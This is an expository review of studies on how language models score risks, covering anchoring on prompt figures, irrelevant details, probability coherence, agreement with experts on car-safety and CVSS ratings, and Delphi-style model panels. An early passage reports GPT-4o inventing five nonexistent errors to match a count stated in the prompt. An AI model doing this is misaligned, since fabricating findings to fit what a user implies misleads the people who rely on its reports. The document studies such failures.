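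Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, changed only the number of errors stated in the prompt. Six models looked for language errors in 123 passages, each of which had between 3 and 7. One prompt overstated the true count by two and another understated it by two, so the stated counts differed by four. Between these prompts, the counts reported by the four GPT and Claude models differed by 3.3 to 3.7, while those reported by the two Gemini models differed by only 0.1 to 0.2. However, the Gemini models missed the true count by two to three errors on average with either prompt.

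Yang points out that the GPT and Claude models may simply have been following instructions, because the prompt presented the count as a fact. More worryingly, GPT-4o made up errors to reach that count. In one passage with four errors, it found one genuine error when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and five invented ones, including spaces that weren't in the text. Someone who tells a model that a site "has about five high risks" may likewise get five, each with a plausible explanation.

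Unlike these numbers, last year's score may contain real information. If an engineer based it on an incident log that the model can't see, the model should take that score into account. But then the new score is partly a copy of the old one, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

A copied score can also hide a change. Suppose last year's score affects a model as much as the wheel affected people, with an anchoring index of 0.36. A hazard was at level 2 last year, and this year's evidence alone would put it at level 4. The model's estimate is 4 − 0.36 × 2 = 3.28, which rounds to 3. If the evidence is the same the year after, the prompt contains a 3 and the estimate is 3.64, which rounds to 4, so the register shows the full increase a year late.

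An organisation can check whether the model is copying old scores by running the prompt without them, then with each old score raised by one level, and then with each lowered by one level. If the new scores follow the altered ones, the model is mostly repeating its input. The simplest precaution is to leave the old scores out of the prompt and compare them with the model's scores afterwards.

Many prompts also include a filled-in example row to show the format, such as "server room flood, likelihood 2, severity 4". Those scores have nothing to do with the other hazards. None of these experiments tested example rows, and Jo and colleagues left examples out because their choice and order could affect the scores. Running the prompt once with the example scored 1 and 2, and again with it scored 5 and 4, would show whether the scores in the other rows change. Using letters instead of numbers in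 the example would show the format without supplying an anchor.

### Irrelevant details

A hazard description may also contain facts that shouldn't affect its score, such as the colour of the pump or the name of the person who reported it. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested how such details affect psychiatric risk scores. They invented 50 patients with 15 relevant characteristics each, such as age, diagnosis and hours of sleep, and asked four models to score each patient's risk of hospitalisation. They then added up to 50 details with little or no medical relevance, five at a time, including eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate. They used four prompt styles and ran each combination five times, which produced 44,000 scores.

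Panda and colleagues measured instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average score with the extra details and without them. The first five details caused the largest jump, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to even a little irrelevant information.

That jump is weaker evidence than it looks. An absolute difference can't be negative, so chance alone will make it positive even if the details have no effect. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the means of two sets of five runs from the same prompt will differ by about 2 points on average. This difference would appear in full when the first five details were added and wouldn't grow as more were added. A second set of five runs without any extra details would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

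This problem does not affect the further growth in instability as the researchers added more details. That growth was significant at the 5% level in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, and in 8 after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini showed it with all four prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed it with only one, where it was no longer significant after the correction. So the effect is real for some models but less general than the abstract suggests. Some of the "insignificant" details, such as exercise and relationship status, may also actually be related to mental health.

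The models' explanations are the most useful part of the study for someone reading a risk register. When asked how much each characteristic contributed to the score, the models gave weights to trivial ones and justified those weights in clinical language. In one response, having a driver's license added 0.5 to the score as a "potential barrier to accessing care or maintaining independence". Picking up litter subtracted 0.1. Nobody checked whether these weights reflected how the models had arrived at their scores, but a reader could easily mistake them for an analysis.

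Instability was generally highest with a prompt that called for formal logic and contributions that "must sum exactly". Panda and colleagues suggest this may be because the model had to put a number on every characteristic. A prompt that asks a model to justify a risk score line by line could have the same effect, so removing irrelevant details from the description before giving it to the model may help.

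### A test where the wording hardly mattered

Prompt changes don't always have large effects. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured how models trade off earlier against later rewards. The resulting patience score changed little across 36 variants of the prompt.

The task differs from likelihood scoring because the prompt contains everything the model needs. The score describes the model's own tendency, so there is no outside fact for the model to get wrong. A model that estimates the yearly chance of a pump failure usually has to supply facts that the prompt leaves out, and an irrelevant cue can affect what it supplies. Fish and colleagues also report a reliability score for how coherent a model's choices are, which helps distinguish a consistent tendency from noise.

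If this explanation is right, the severity of a fully described harm should be more stable than its likelihood, because the model only has to match it to a table. An organisation could test this by rewording its prompt several times and comparing how much each column moves. (Averaging over the rewordings can then smooth out some of the variation, though not an error that all of them share.)

### Do the probabilities fit together?

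Coherence tests ask a model several related questions instead of several versions of one question. The rules of probability limit which answers can be true together, so an evaluator can find errors without waiting for outcomes. The table shows three such tests for computer outages in the coming year. The model answers each question separately.

| Test | Events | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
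| Complements | An outage of over 1 hour; no outage of over 1 hour | Must add up to 100% | 30% and 80% |
| Partition | Longest outage is at most 1 hour (or there is none); over 1 and up to 8 hours; over 8 hours | Must add up to 100% | 70%, 30% and 20% |
| Nested events | An outage of over 1 hour; an outage of over 8 hours | The longer outage can't be more likely | 10% and 15% |

An early study of this kind is Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One was

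P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The results often differed from zero, in a pattern psychologists had already found in people. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out close to zero, while those with more plus terms, like this one, came out too high. Larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation is that each answer is a compromise between the model's underlying estimate and a starting assumption centred on 50%. If θ is the underlying probability, N the amount of evidence the model draws on and β the strength of the starting assumption, the average answer is

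θ × N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 10% for A, 5% for B without A, and 15% for either, which are consistent because the first two add up to the third. The stated probabilities are then 18%, 14% and 22%, so the first two minus the third is 10 percentage points instead of zero. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this account, but a rival explanation based on random noise fits the overall pattern in their data just as well.

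This sort of bias would be serious in a risk register, because the same formula turns a 1% hazard into 10.8%. A complement test wouldn't detect it, since the model would give 10.8% for the event and 89.2% for its opposite, which add up to 100%. A test that partitions the possibilities into five outcomes would detect it, because the answers would add up to 130%. An evaluator who can run only one test should therefore choose a partition with many outcomes.

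Newer models seem to do better on at least one of these tests. Jhang cites a study of whether a combined event ("the pump fails and the alarm is off") gets a higher probability than one of its parts. Jhang reports violation rates of 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people.

Forecasting systems still make large errors of this kind. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and questions from ForecastBench, along with related questions written by another model. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the sum was off by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error). For sets of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes that covered every possibility, the sum was off by about 47 points.

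### Why consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Yuan and colleagues then repaired the forecasts with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each question, this model received the related questions, GPT-5.1's probabilities and the reasoning behind them, and produced a new probability. Training rewarded the model about equally for a good Brier score on questions with known outcomes, consistency between related answers, and staying close to the original forecasts.

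On 1,587 later questions, the repair cut the three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Yuan and colleagues ran comparisons that suggest the greater consistency did not cause the improvement in accuracy.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in complement and partition violations | Change in nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
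| Repair trained without the consistency reward | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Repair without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Training without the consistency reward gave about the same accuracy (p = 0.70 for the difference) but far more consistency violations. Removing the reasoning left the forecasts nearly as consistent but eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. The two methods that removed every violation improved the Brier score only slightly or made it worse. So most of the gain in accuracy came from learning how the evidence in the reasoning related to past outcomes, and the consistency reward mainly improved consistency.

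In an example from the paper, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest change that fixes this makes both forecasts 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it worse. The rule shows that something is wrong but not which number to change, though the evidence behind the forecasts might.

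Making the smallest change that gives a consistent set of forecasts can't increase their total squared distance from the true probabilities, because the true probabilities are always consistent. But a single forecast can still get worse, including the one that a decision depends on. In the second case, the first forecast gets worse even though the total falls from 0.04 to 0.025. Other ways of forcing consistency, such as telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own answers, don't have this guarantee.

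Consistent answers can also be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. Similarly, a model that assigns a 30% chance to an outage and a 70% chance to no outage passes the complement test even if the true chance of an outage is 3%.

Coherence tests are still useful for rare hazards, where an organisation may wait decades for outcomes. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that a hospital will lose its network this year. When it is asked separately about ten possible causes that cover every case, it gives each a 2% chance of causing the year's first loss. The ten answers should add up to 5%, but they total 20%, perhaps because the model rarely states a probability below 2%. The hospital then knows that some of the figures are wrong. It could divide each cause's figure by four to make them fit, but if the true chance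 of losing the network is 1%, the eleven figures would agree with one another and still overstate the risk fivefold.

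## Comparisons with expert ratings in safety and security

Many hazards are too rare for anyone to check a probability against outcomes, so researchers often compare a model's scores with experts' scores. These comparisons come closest to the task of filling in a risk matrix, because the model reads a description of a hazard and picks a level. However, a gap between a model's score and an expert's doesn't show which score is wrong.

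### Rating a car that accelerates by itself

Engineers who follow the car-safety standard ISO 26262 rate each dangerous situation on three scales.

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often cars are in that situation. Ordinary city driving is E4.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the driver or other people could avoid harm. At C1, at least 99% of people could do so, and at C3 fewer than 90% could.

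None of these three ratings is the probability that the part fails. The standard's lookup table converts them to a safety level from A to D, or to "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. Krisper noted that if no rating is 0, the table in effect adds the three numbers. A total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C, 10 means D, and anything lower means QM.

Wu and colleagues built the SAFARI benchmark from 3,000 such assessments, which certified engineers had produced for real car projects. Every case involves the same fault, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and distances vary. Nine models rated 1,000 test cases. Each prompt included three solved cases, and in a second condition it also included an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering.

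The researchers report accuracy and macro-F1, which gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. For each level, let p be the share of the model's answers at that level that were correct, and r the share of cases truly at that level that the model rated correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of 2pr/(p + r) over the levels. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are QM, 20 are A, 15 are B and 5 are C. A model that always answers QM has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.19.

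| Model | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, with written reasoning | Macro-F1, examples only | Macro-F1, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 21.4% | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.7% | 44.6% | 0.259 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.2% | 37.7% | 0.217 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.7% | 53.3% | 0.178 | 0.247 |

No model exceeded 53.3% accuracy or a macro-F1 of 0.261. Written reasoning raised the accuracy of most models, but the models also more often made the dangerous mistake of answering QM for cases that the engineers had rated A, B or C. They did so in 14.9% of those cases without written reasoning and 41.0% with it. For level C, the highest level in the dataset, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. QM is very common in the dataset, so a model that answers QM more often can gain accuracy while missing more of the cases that need protection.

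After reading a selection of errors, Wu and colleagues attributed these to controllability in particular. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers rated it E4, S3 and C1, which add up to 8 and give level B. A model got exposure and severity right but rated controllability C3, which raises the total to 10 and gives level D. Exposure was also a problem, as GPT-5.5's macro-F1 was 0.214 for exposure and 0.216 for controllability, compared with 0.514 for severity.

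A few crude rules beat most combinations of model and prompt on severity and controllability. The severity rule assigned S3 to every pedestrian or cyclist and otherwise used the difference in speed. The controllability rule assigned C2 if the car had no driver or the other road user was within the safe distance, and C0 otherwise. The severity rule beat 12 of the 18 combinations, and the controllability rule beat 13 even though it can never produce a C1 or a C3. The rules beat only five combinations on the final safety level and none on exposure.

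The written hazard descriptions were also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A judge model, whose scores correlated strongly with engineers' scores, gave nearly full marks for naming the people at risk, but no model scored above 0.20 out of 1 for describing the chain of events leading to the accident. Missing information may explain some of the low scores. In one published example, the engineers wrote that the road was downhill, but the scenario as printed contains no information about a slope.

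Unreliable reference ratings probably don't explain the poor results. Two engineers checked each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. They would probably have agreed less often if they had rated the cases from scratch instead of checking existing answers. The 90% also covers more than the safety levels, but it is still far above 53%.

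### When experts see the model's answer first

Machine safety uses a simpler rule with three yes-or-no questions: whether the injury could be serious, whether someone is often or continuously in the danger zone, and whether the harm is nearly impossible to avoid. The answers determine the required performance level, from a to e, which specifies how dependable a safeguard must be. The level starts at a, rises by two steps if the injury could be serious, and rises by one step for each other "yes". For example, a press needs level d if it could crush a hand and closes too fast to escape, but workers rarely reach into it.

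If a prompt states the three answers and the rule, the model only has to count, so a high score doesn't show that it can tell from an engineer's description whether a worker would have time to pull back.

Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, had ChatGPT analyse risks for motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses, and compared the results with existing analyses. The two agreed completely, but only after an expert had reviewed ChatGPT's answers and it had revised them in response. The final agreement therefore reflects the expert's knowledge as well as the model's. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues.)

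Experts also saw the model's scores first in the survey reported in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* ChatGPT 3.5 produced those scores in November 2023, so the survey is now mostly of historical interest. Thirteen product-safety professionals made 24 assessments of the model's failure tables for fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds and dry erase boards, grading each part from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

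| Part of the output | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Completeness of the list of failures | 3.38 |
| Severity scores | 2.58 |
| Likelihood scores | 2.35 |
| Detection scores | 2.30 |

These grades show that the experts disliked the scores, but nobody asked the experts for scores of their own, so we can't tell how far off they thought the model was. Their comments give some idea of whether they found the scores too high or too low. One expert found the numbers "too severe and too common", and another thought that nearly all the hazards had likelihoods at the high end. But a third thought a severity of 5 was too low for a drainage fault that could flood a house. Experts also objected that the table gave no reasons or data for its numbers. Seeing the model's scores may also have moved the experts' judgments closer to them, so a design like this could hide some disagreement.

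### How a software flaw gets its score

CVSS is a system for scoring the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Four of its eight components describe how easily an attacker could use the flaw: where the attack can come from, how complicated it is, what access rights it requires, and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. Three more describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data stay unaltered) and availability. The last, scope, is whether the damage extends to a part of the system under a different security authority.

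Each component has a fixed weight. If the scope doesn't change, version 3.1 calculates

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

where C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. (If impact is zero, so is the score.)

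Suppose any logged-in user can exploit a flaw over the internet, without special conditions or a victim's help. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. If the damage to confidentiality and integrity is low, the impact is 2.51 and the score is 5.4 ("medium"). If the damage to both is high, the impact is 5.18 and the score is 8.1 ("high"). Misjudging these two components can therefore change the priority of a repair.

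CVSS doesn't estimate how likely someone is to attack a particular organisation. An easily exploited flaw on a computer with no network connection may pose little risk. A CVSS score can therefore help to fill in the severity column of a risk matrix, but it can't replace a separate estimate of likelihood.

### Short descriptions and shared mistakes

Jafarikhah and colleagues tested six models on more than 31,000 entries from the public list of known software flaws. The models read a short description of each flaw (median length 271 characters) and chose a value for each CVSS component. The researchers treated the published values as correct and compared the models with a baseline that always chose the most common value.

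| Component | Most common value | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% |
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% |
| Average of all eight | 57.4% | 79.0% |

GPT-5 was the best model overall, but its 79% accuracy was for individual components, not whole severity scores. If its errors on the eight components were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of the flaws. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to occur together in difficult entries.

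The models often failed on the same flaws. All six misjudged availability for 28.7% of the flaws and attack complexity for 17.9%. A program that the researchers trained to combine the six answers had an average accuracy of 79.54%, compared with 78.55% for GPT-5 alone. Combining models therefore corrected few mistakes, which is consistent with the Claude models' shared errors on the Polymarket questions.

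The researchers think that the descriptions lack necessary details. This is plausible, but part of their evidence is GPT-4o's own explanation of a small sample of its errors, and a model's account of its mistakes can easily be wrong. Answers were not noticeably better when descriptions were longer or named more products and organisations, and adding the type of weakness and the affected product didn't help much.

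In a trial with 1,000 entries, adding a flaw's official identification number raised accuracy a lot because the models could recall the published ratings, so Jafarikhah and colleagues left the numbers out of the main test. An organisation that tests a model on well-known flaws should leave them out too, or it may measure the model's memory instead of its judgment.

### Why bug reports push the scores up

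If a lack of detail were the main problem, complete reports should produce better scores. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) used 240 reports from Huntr, a platform where outside researchers report software flaws for a reward. The reports typically describe the flaw, show how to exploit it and explain the possible harm. The software's maker and the researcher had agreed on each reference score.

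Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored the 240 reports with up to four styles of prompt. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level (none, low, medium, high or critical) for 119 reports, or 49.6%. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 94, or 39.2%. One small model reached 56.3% after further training, but the researchers chose the training settings using results on the same reports, so this figure is probably too high. The models tested are well behind current ones.

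Most errors were overestimates. Depending on the model and prompt, the models overestimated between 45.4% and 91.0% of the scores and underestimated between 7.2% and 47.9%. The combination with 47.9% underestimates must have had roughly as many overestimates, since every combination overestimated at least 45.4% of the scores.

With an example report in the prompt, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Unbiased errors could explain some of this, because a wrong rating for a flaw near the bottom of the scale will usually be too high. The overall totals are stronger evidence that the models overrate severity. No model put more than ten reports in the low category, and seven of the eight put more in the high category than the 77 that belonged there.

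Feng and colleagues read four reports and the models' explanations closely and found three causes.

- The models treated possible harm as actual harm. One flaw allowed an attacker to overwrite files, and the report mentioned that someone could use this to plant login keys. The reference score counted no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss as high.
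- The models treated serious damage as a change of scope. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files. The scope stays the same, because one authority controls both Word and the files. All eight models said that it changed.
- The models assumed the worst when information was missing. If a report didn't explain how an attacker could reach the faulty code, for example, they tended to choose the more severe possibility.

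Four reports are enough to show how these errors arise, but not how often they occur. The causes probably aren't limited to software. People who report software flaws usually earn more for severe ones, so they have a reason to stress what an attacker could do. A hospital department that wants a new pump has a similar reason to stress the worst harm the old one could cause.

The researchers also had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, score a report of a flaw that let someone change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. Claude gave it 6.1, based on the possibility that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the report hadn't claimed. They then had a model rewrite the report as a form with separate fields for what the reporter had claimed and what the demonstration had shown. With this version, Claude's score fell to 4.2.

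The score of 6.1 was higher than the flaw's 3.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database but lower than its 8.1 on Huntr. The two published scores differed for three of the four reports in this part of the study.

### Two official scores for one flaw

Such disagreements are common. Software companies, research groups and other organisations publish entries for newly discovered flaws and often score them, and the National Vulnerability Database may add its own score. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared the two scores and found that they conflicted for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 flaws in their analysis that had both.

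That figure may overstate the disagreement, because the database's analysts may not add a score when they accept the issuer's. If every flaw with only the issuer's score counts as agreement, the share with conflicting scores falls to about 37%.

The same organisation can also give different ratings to flaws that it describes in the same words. Zhang and colleagues grouped flaws with identical descriptions, weakness types and affected products. In Microsoft's ratings, 75 of 159 such groups contained more than one combination of component values. Cisco was more consistent, with 4 of 41. Some of these differences may be justified, since companies reuse standard wording and know details that they don't publish. But if two flaws have the same description and different reference ratings, a model that reads only the description and rates both the same must get at least one wrong. This limits the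 accuracy that any model could have reached in a test like that of Jafarikhah and colleagues.

Individual raters are also inconsistent. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an experiment by Wunder and others in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same flaws again.

Some disagreements are reasonable, such as when the maker of a version of Linux scores a flaw lower than a general rating would because a security feature, on by default, makes the flaw harder to exploit there. Others come from different scoring habits. In the researchers' statistical analysis, software companies that disagreed with the database tended to score about 1.2 points higher than the database, while research organisations tended to score about 1.1 points lower.

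The database's analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst case when important information is missing. Feng and colleagues count the same assumption as an error when a model makes it. A model could therefore follow the practice of one group of experts and fail a test that uses another group's scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of programs trained on one organisation's ratings could drop by 40% on another's. (Such differences also matter when people reuse a model's scores as data.)

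Before using a model to score flaws, an organisation should decide whose practice the model should follow and write down how it should score flaws when information is missing. Without a rule for missing information, a tester can't tell whether a high score is a mistake or a cautious choice.

### Do models underestimate risk?

Pinto and colleagues conclude that models consistently underestimate cybersecurity risks. On a scale from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk), the 50 professionals in their study gave an average rating of 3.60, and the five models averaged 1.94. If a matrix divided this scale into five equal levels, the professionals' average would fall in the second-lowest level and the models' average in the lowest.

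The participants acted as security analysts assessing a supplier. They read the supplier's answers to 18 questions, one for each item in a widely used list of security controls, and rated the risk for each. ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Scout each did the same task five times, and the researchers averaged the runs.

The results show only that the models gave lower ratings than the professionals. The word "underestimate" is accurate only if the professionals were right, and the study can't show that because the supplier is fictional, so nobody can check whether it later suffered an attack.

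The gap may exist because the professionals didn't fully believe the supplier. The researchers had found in real assessments that suppliers tend to describe their own security favourably, and they wrote the answers in the same style. For example, the supplier says that it can restore critical data within 8 hours, and that specialised teams run regular penetration tests and promptly fix what they find. An experienced analyst may discount such statements, but if they are true, a low rating could be correct. The researchers could test this by telling half of the participants that an independent auditor had confirmed every answer. If distrust caused the gap, the gap should be smaller in that group.

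The scale may also have contributed because it had labels only at its ends, so one person's 2 could mean the same as another's 4. The professionals ranged from newcomers to people with more than ten years of experience, and the researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts.

An average can also hide how many people disagreed with the models, so comparing averages isn't enough. Suppose 40 of the 50 professionals gave an answer a 2, while the other ten didn't trust it at all and gave it a 10. The average would be 3.6, although four fifths of the professionals would have given almost the same rating as the models.

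The other studies don't support the claim that models generally rate risks too low. On the Huntr reports, the models mostly scored too high. In SAFARI, asking for written reasoning nearly tripled how often a model answered QM when the engineers had chosen a safety level. The direction of the error can change with the task and even with the prompt, so a fixed correction, such as adding 1.7 points to every model score, would make some assessments worse.

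### The right order at the wrong level

A model can rank risks in the same order as experts but still score them higher or lower. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on both the ranking and the scores themselves in a study of language models' dangerous abilities, mainly in chemistry and biology. A judge model scored how well other models resisted attempts to misuse them ("defense") and how useful their harmful answers would be ("harm"). Three experts scored a sample of the same material.

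| | Defense | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts (intraclass correlation) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on order between judge and experts (Spearman correlation) | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Judge's average score minus experts' average score, out of 100 | +23.8 | +18.4 |

An intraclass correlation is close to 1 when raters give nearly the same scores. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't change if someone adds 20 points to every score.

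The judge gave higher scores than the experts for both defense and harm. Higher defense scores make a model look safer and higher harm scores make it look more dangerous, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models and not to measure how dangerous they are.

Agreement on order was also far from perfect. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.78 means that the judge and the experts order a random pair of items the same way about 79% of the time. A correlation of 0.63 means they do so about 72% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

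The next table shows how an error in level affects a risk register. The scores are invented, and every hazard with 60 points or more is red.

| Hazard | Experts | Model | Model minus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 (red) | 95 (red) | 75 (red) |
| B | 55 | 80 (red) | 60 (red) |
| C | 45 | 60 (red) | 40 |
| D | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| E | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The model and the experts rank the hazards in the same order, but the model's scores put three times as many hazards in the red zone as the experts' do. Subtracting the average difference of 20 points from the model's scores helps, but hazard B is still red because the difference varies between hazards.

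An organisation can estimate such a correction by having experts score a few dozen of its hazards and comparing their scores with the model's. It should then test the correction on other hazards, because a gap that is fairly constant for minor risks may be different for serious ones. The correction only brings the model's scores into line with the experts' scores overall, so it helps only if the experts' scores are about right overall.

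### What agreement with experts can show

Disagreement among experts limits how often a model can agree with them. Suppose two engineers each choose the right level for 80% of hazards, and their errors are independent. Both are right for 64% of hazards and both are wrong for 4%. If they choose the same wrong level for half of that 4%, they agree on 66% of hazards. A model that always chose the right level would match each engineer only 80% of the time. A model that matched one engineer 66% of the time would agree with that engineer as often as the other engineer does.

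A figure such as "the model agreed with the expert in 50% of cases" means little without the rate at which two experts agree on the same cases. SAFARI provides something close to this, and the models did much worse than the engineers. Feng and colleagues have no such figure for their 240 reports and acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the models' apparent error is really disagreement among assessors.

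An organisation can avoid most of these problems in a small test of its own. Two human experts should rate the same hazards as the model, without seeing each other's scores or the model's. The organisation can then compare the model with each expert and the experts with each other, checking separately whether they rank the hazards in the same order and whether their scores are similarly high. It should also count how often the model gives a low score to a hazard that both experts consider serious, because SAFARI shows that this error can become more common even when overall accuracy rises.

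High agreement is also limited as evidence because a model and an expert can make the same mistake. Both may have learned from the same published scores, or both may overrate the kinds of accident that get the most attention. Shared mistakes matter less for severity when a written rule sets the level, but no such rule determines how often a pump will fail. A model that agrees with experts about the failure rate may only be repeating a common belief, and an organisation would need failure records to check it.

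## Estimates of quantities that nobody can observe

Some hazards have no failure records. A hospital can't look up how often criminals with next year's AI tools will break into its network, and a new reactor design has no accident history. Risk assessors usually ask experts to estimate the likelihood in such cases, and researchers have begun to ask language models to take the experts' place. Nobody can check these estimates directly, so the evidence for and against them comes from indirect tests.

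### The Delphi method, with people and with models

The Delphi method collects estimates from a group while limiting the members' influence on one another. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. A typical study has four steps.

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and separately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower ones.
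3. The experts revise their estimates, sometimes over several rounds.
4. The facilitator combines the final estimates, often by taking the mean or the median.

This is slow. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, and a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts several years.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave all the roles to language models. Each panel was one model prompted five times, each time with a different persona (a short description of an imaginary expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer). The model also played the facilitator. The runs reported in the paper cost about $530 in total.

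### A test with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on numbers they could check. They used three benchmarks (fixed sets of hacking exercises) that had published success rates for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other rates and descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing rate. They repeated this for every rate.

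The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two leading models in the study. It compares these errors with those from always guessing the average of the visible success rates. The last two columns show how closely the estimates tracked the true figures, with and without the names and descriptions.

| Benchmark | Error, GPT-5.1 | Error, Opus 4.1 | Error, simple rule | Correlation, names and descriptions withheld | Correlation, everything shown |
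|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 | −0.40 | 0.92 |

Across the three benchmarks, the two models' overall correlations with the true figures were between 0.91 and 0.98. The BountyBench correlation of 0.71 is lower because it compares agents only within one type of task. Agents are much better at repairing flaws than detecting them, so a panel can get a high overall correlation on BountyBench partly by giving higher estimates for repair tasks.

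The panels also gave a plausible range with each estimate. These ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompt didn't specify how often they should contain it, but a reader who treated them as 90% ranges would be too confident.

This test used a single round of estimates, so it shows how well the personas estimated but not whether the Delphi revision helped.

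### Withholding the evidence

If an estimate stays the same whatever a piece of evidence shows, it isn't based on that evidence. Removing or changing the evidence can therefore show whether a model used it, even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model reads a pump's maintenance log, rates the pump's likelihood of failure at 3, and cites the log in its explanation. If it also gives a 3 without the log, and a 3 when the log shows twice as many failures, the score doesn't reflect what the log says.

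The panels passed this test. Their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the names of agents and benchmarks with neutral labels and removed the descriptions. Guessing produces the negative correlations here. If three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, someone who guesses each score by averaging the other two, which are visible, will estimate 40%, 35% and 15%, giving the best agent the lowest estimate.

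Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' identities, but memorisation of the agents' results can't explain most of the accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall each agent's Cybench score without any other information, the average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times as large as in the main test. Errors also rose only slightly for agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended.

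The agent descriptions are a bigger concern. A program generated them from published documents, and the one for Claude 4 Opus on Cybench includes the words "Higher success rate suggests substantially improved autonomous cybersecurity reasoning". If the prompt contained this description when the panel estimated Claude 4 Opus's success rate, it revealed part of the answer.

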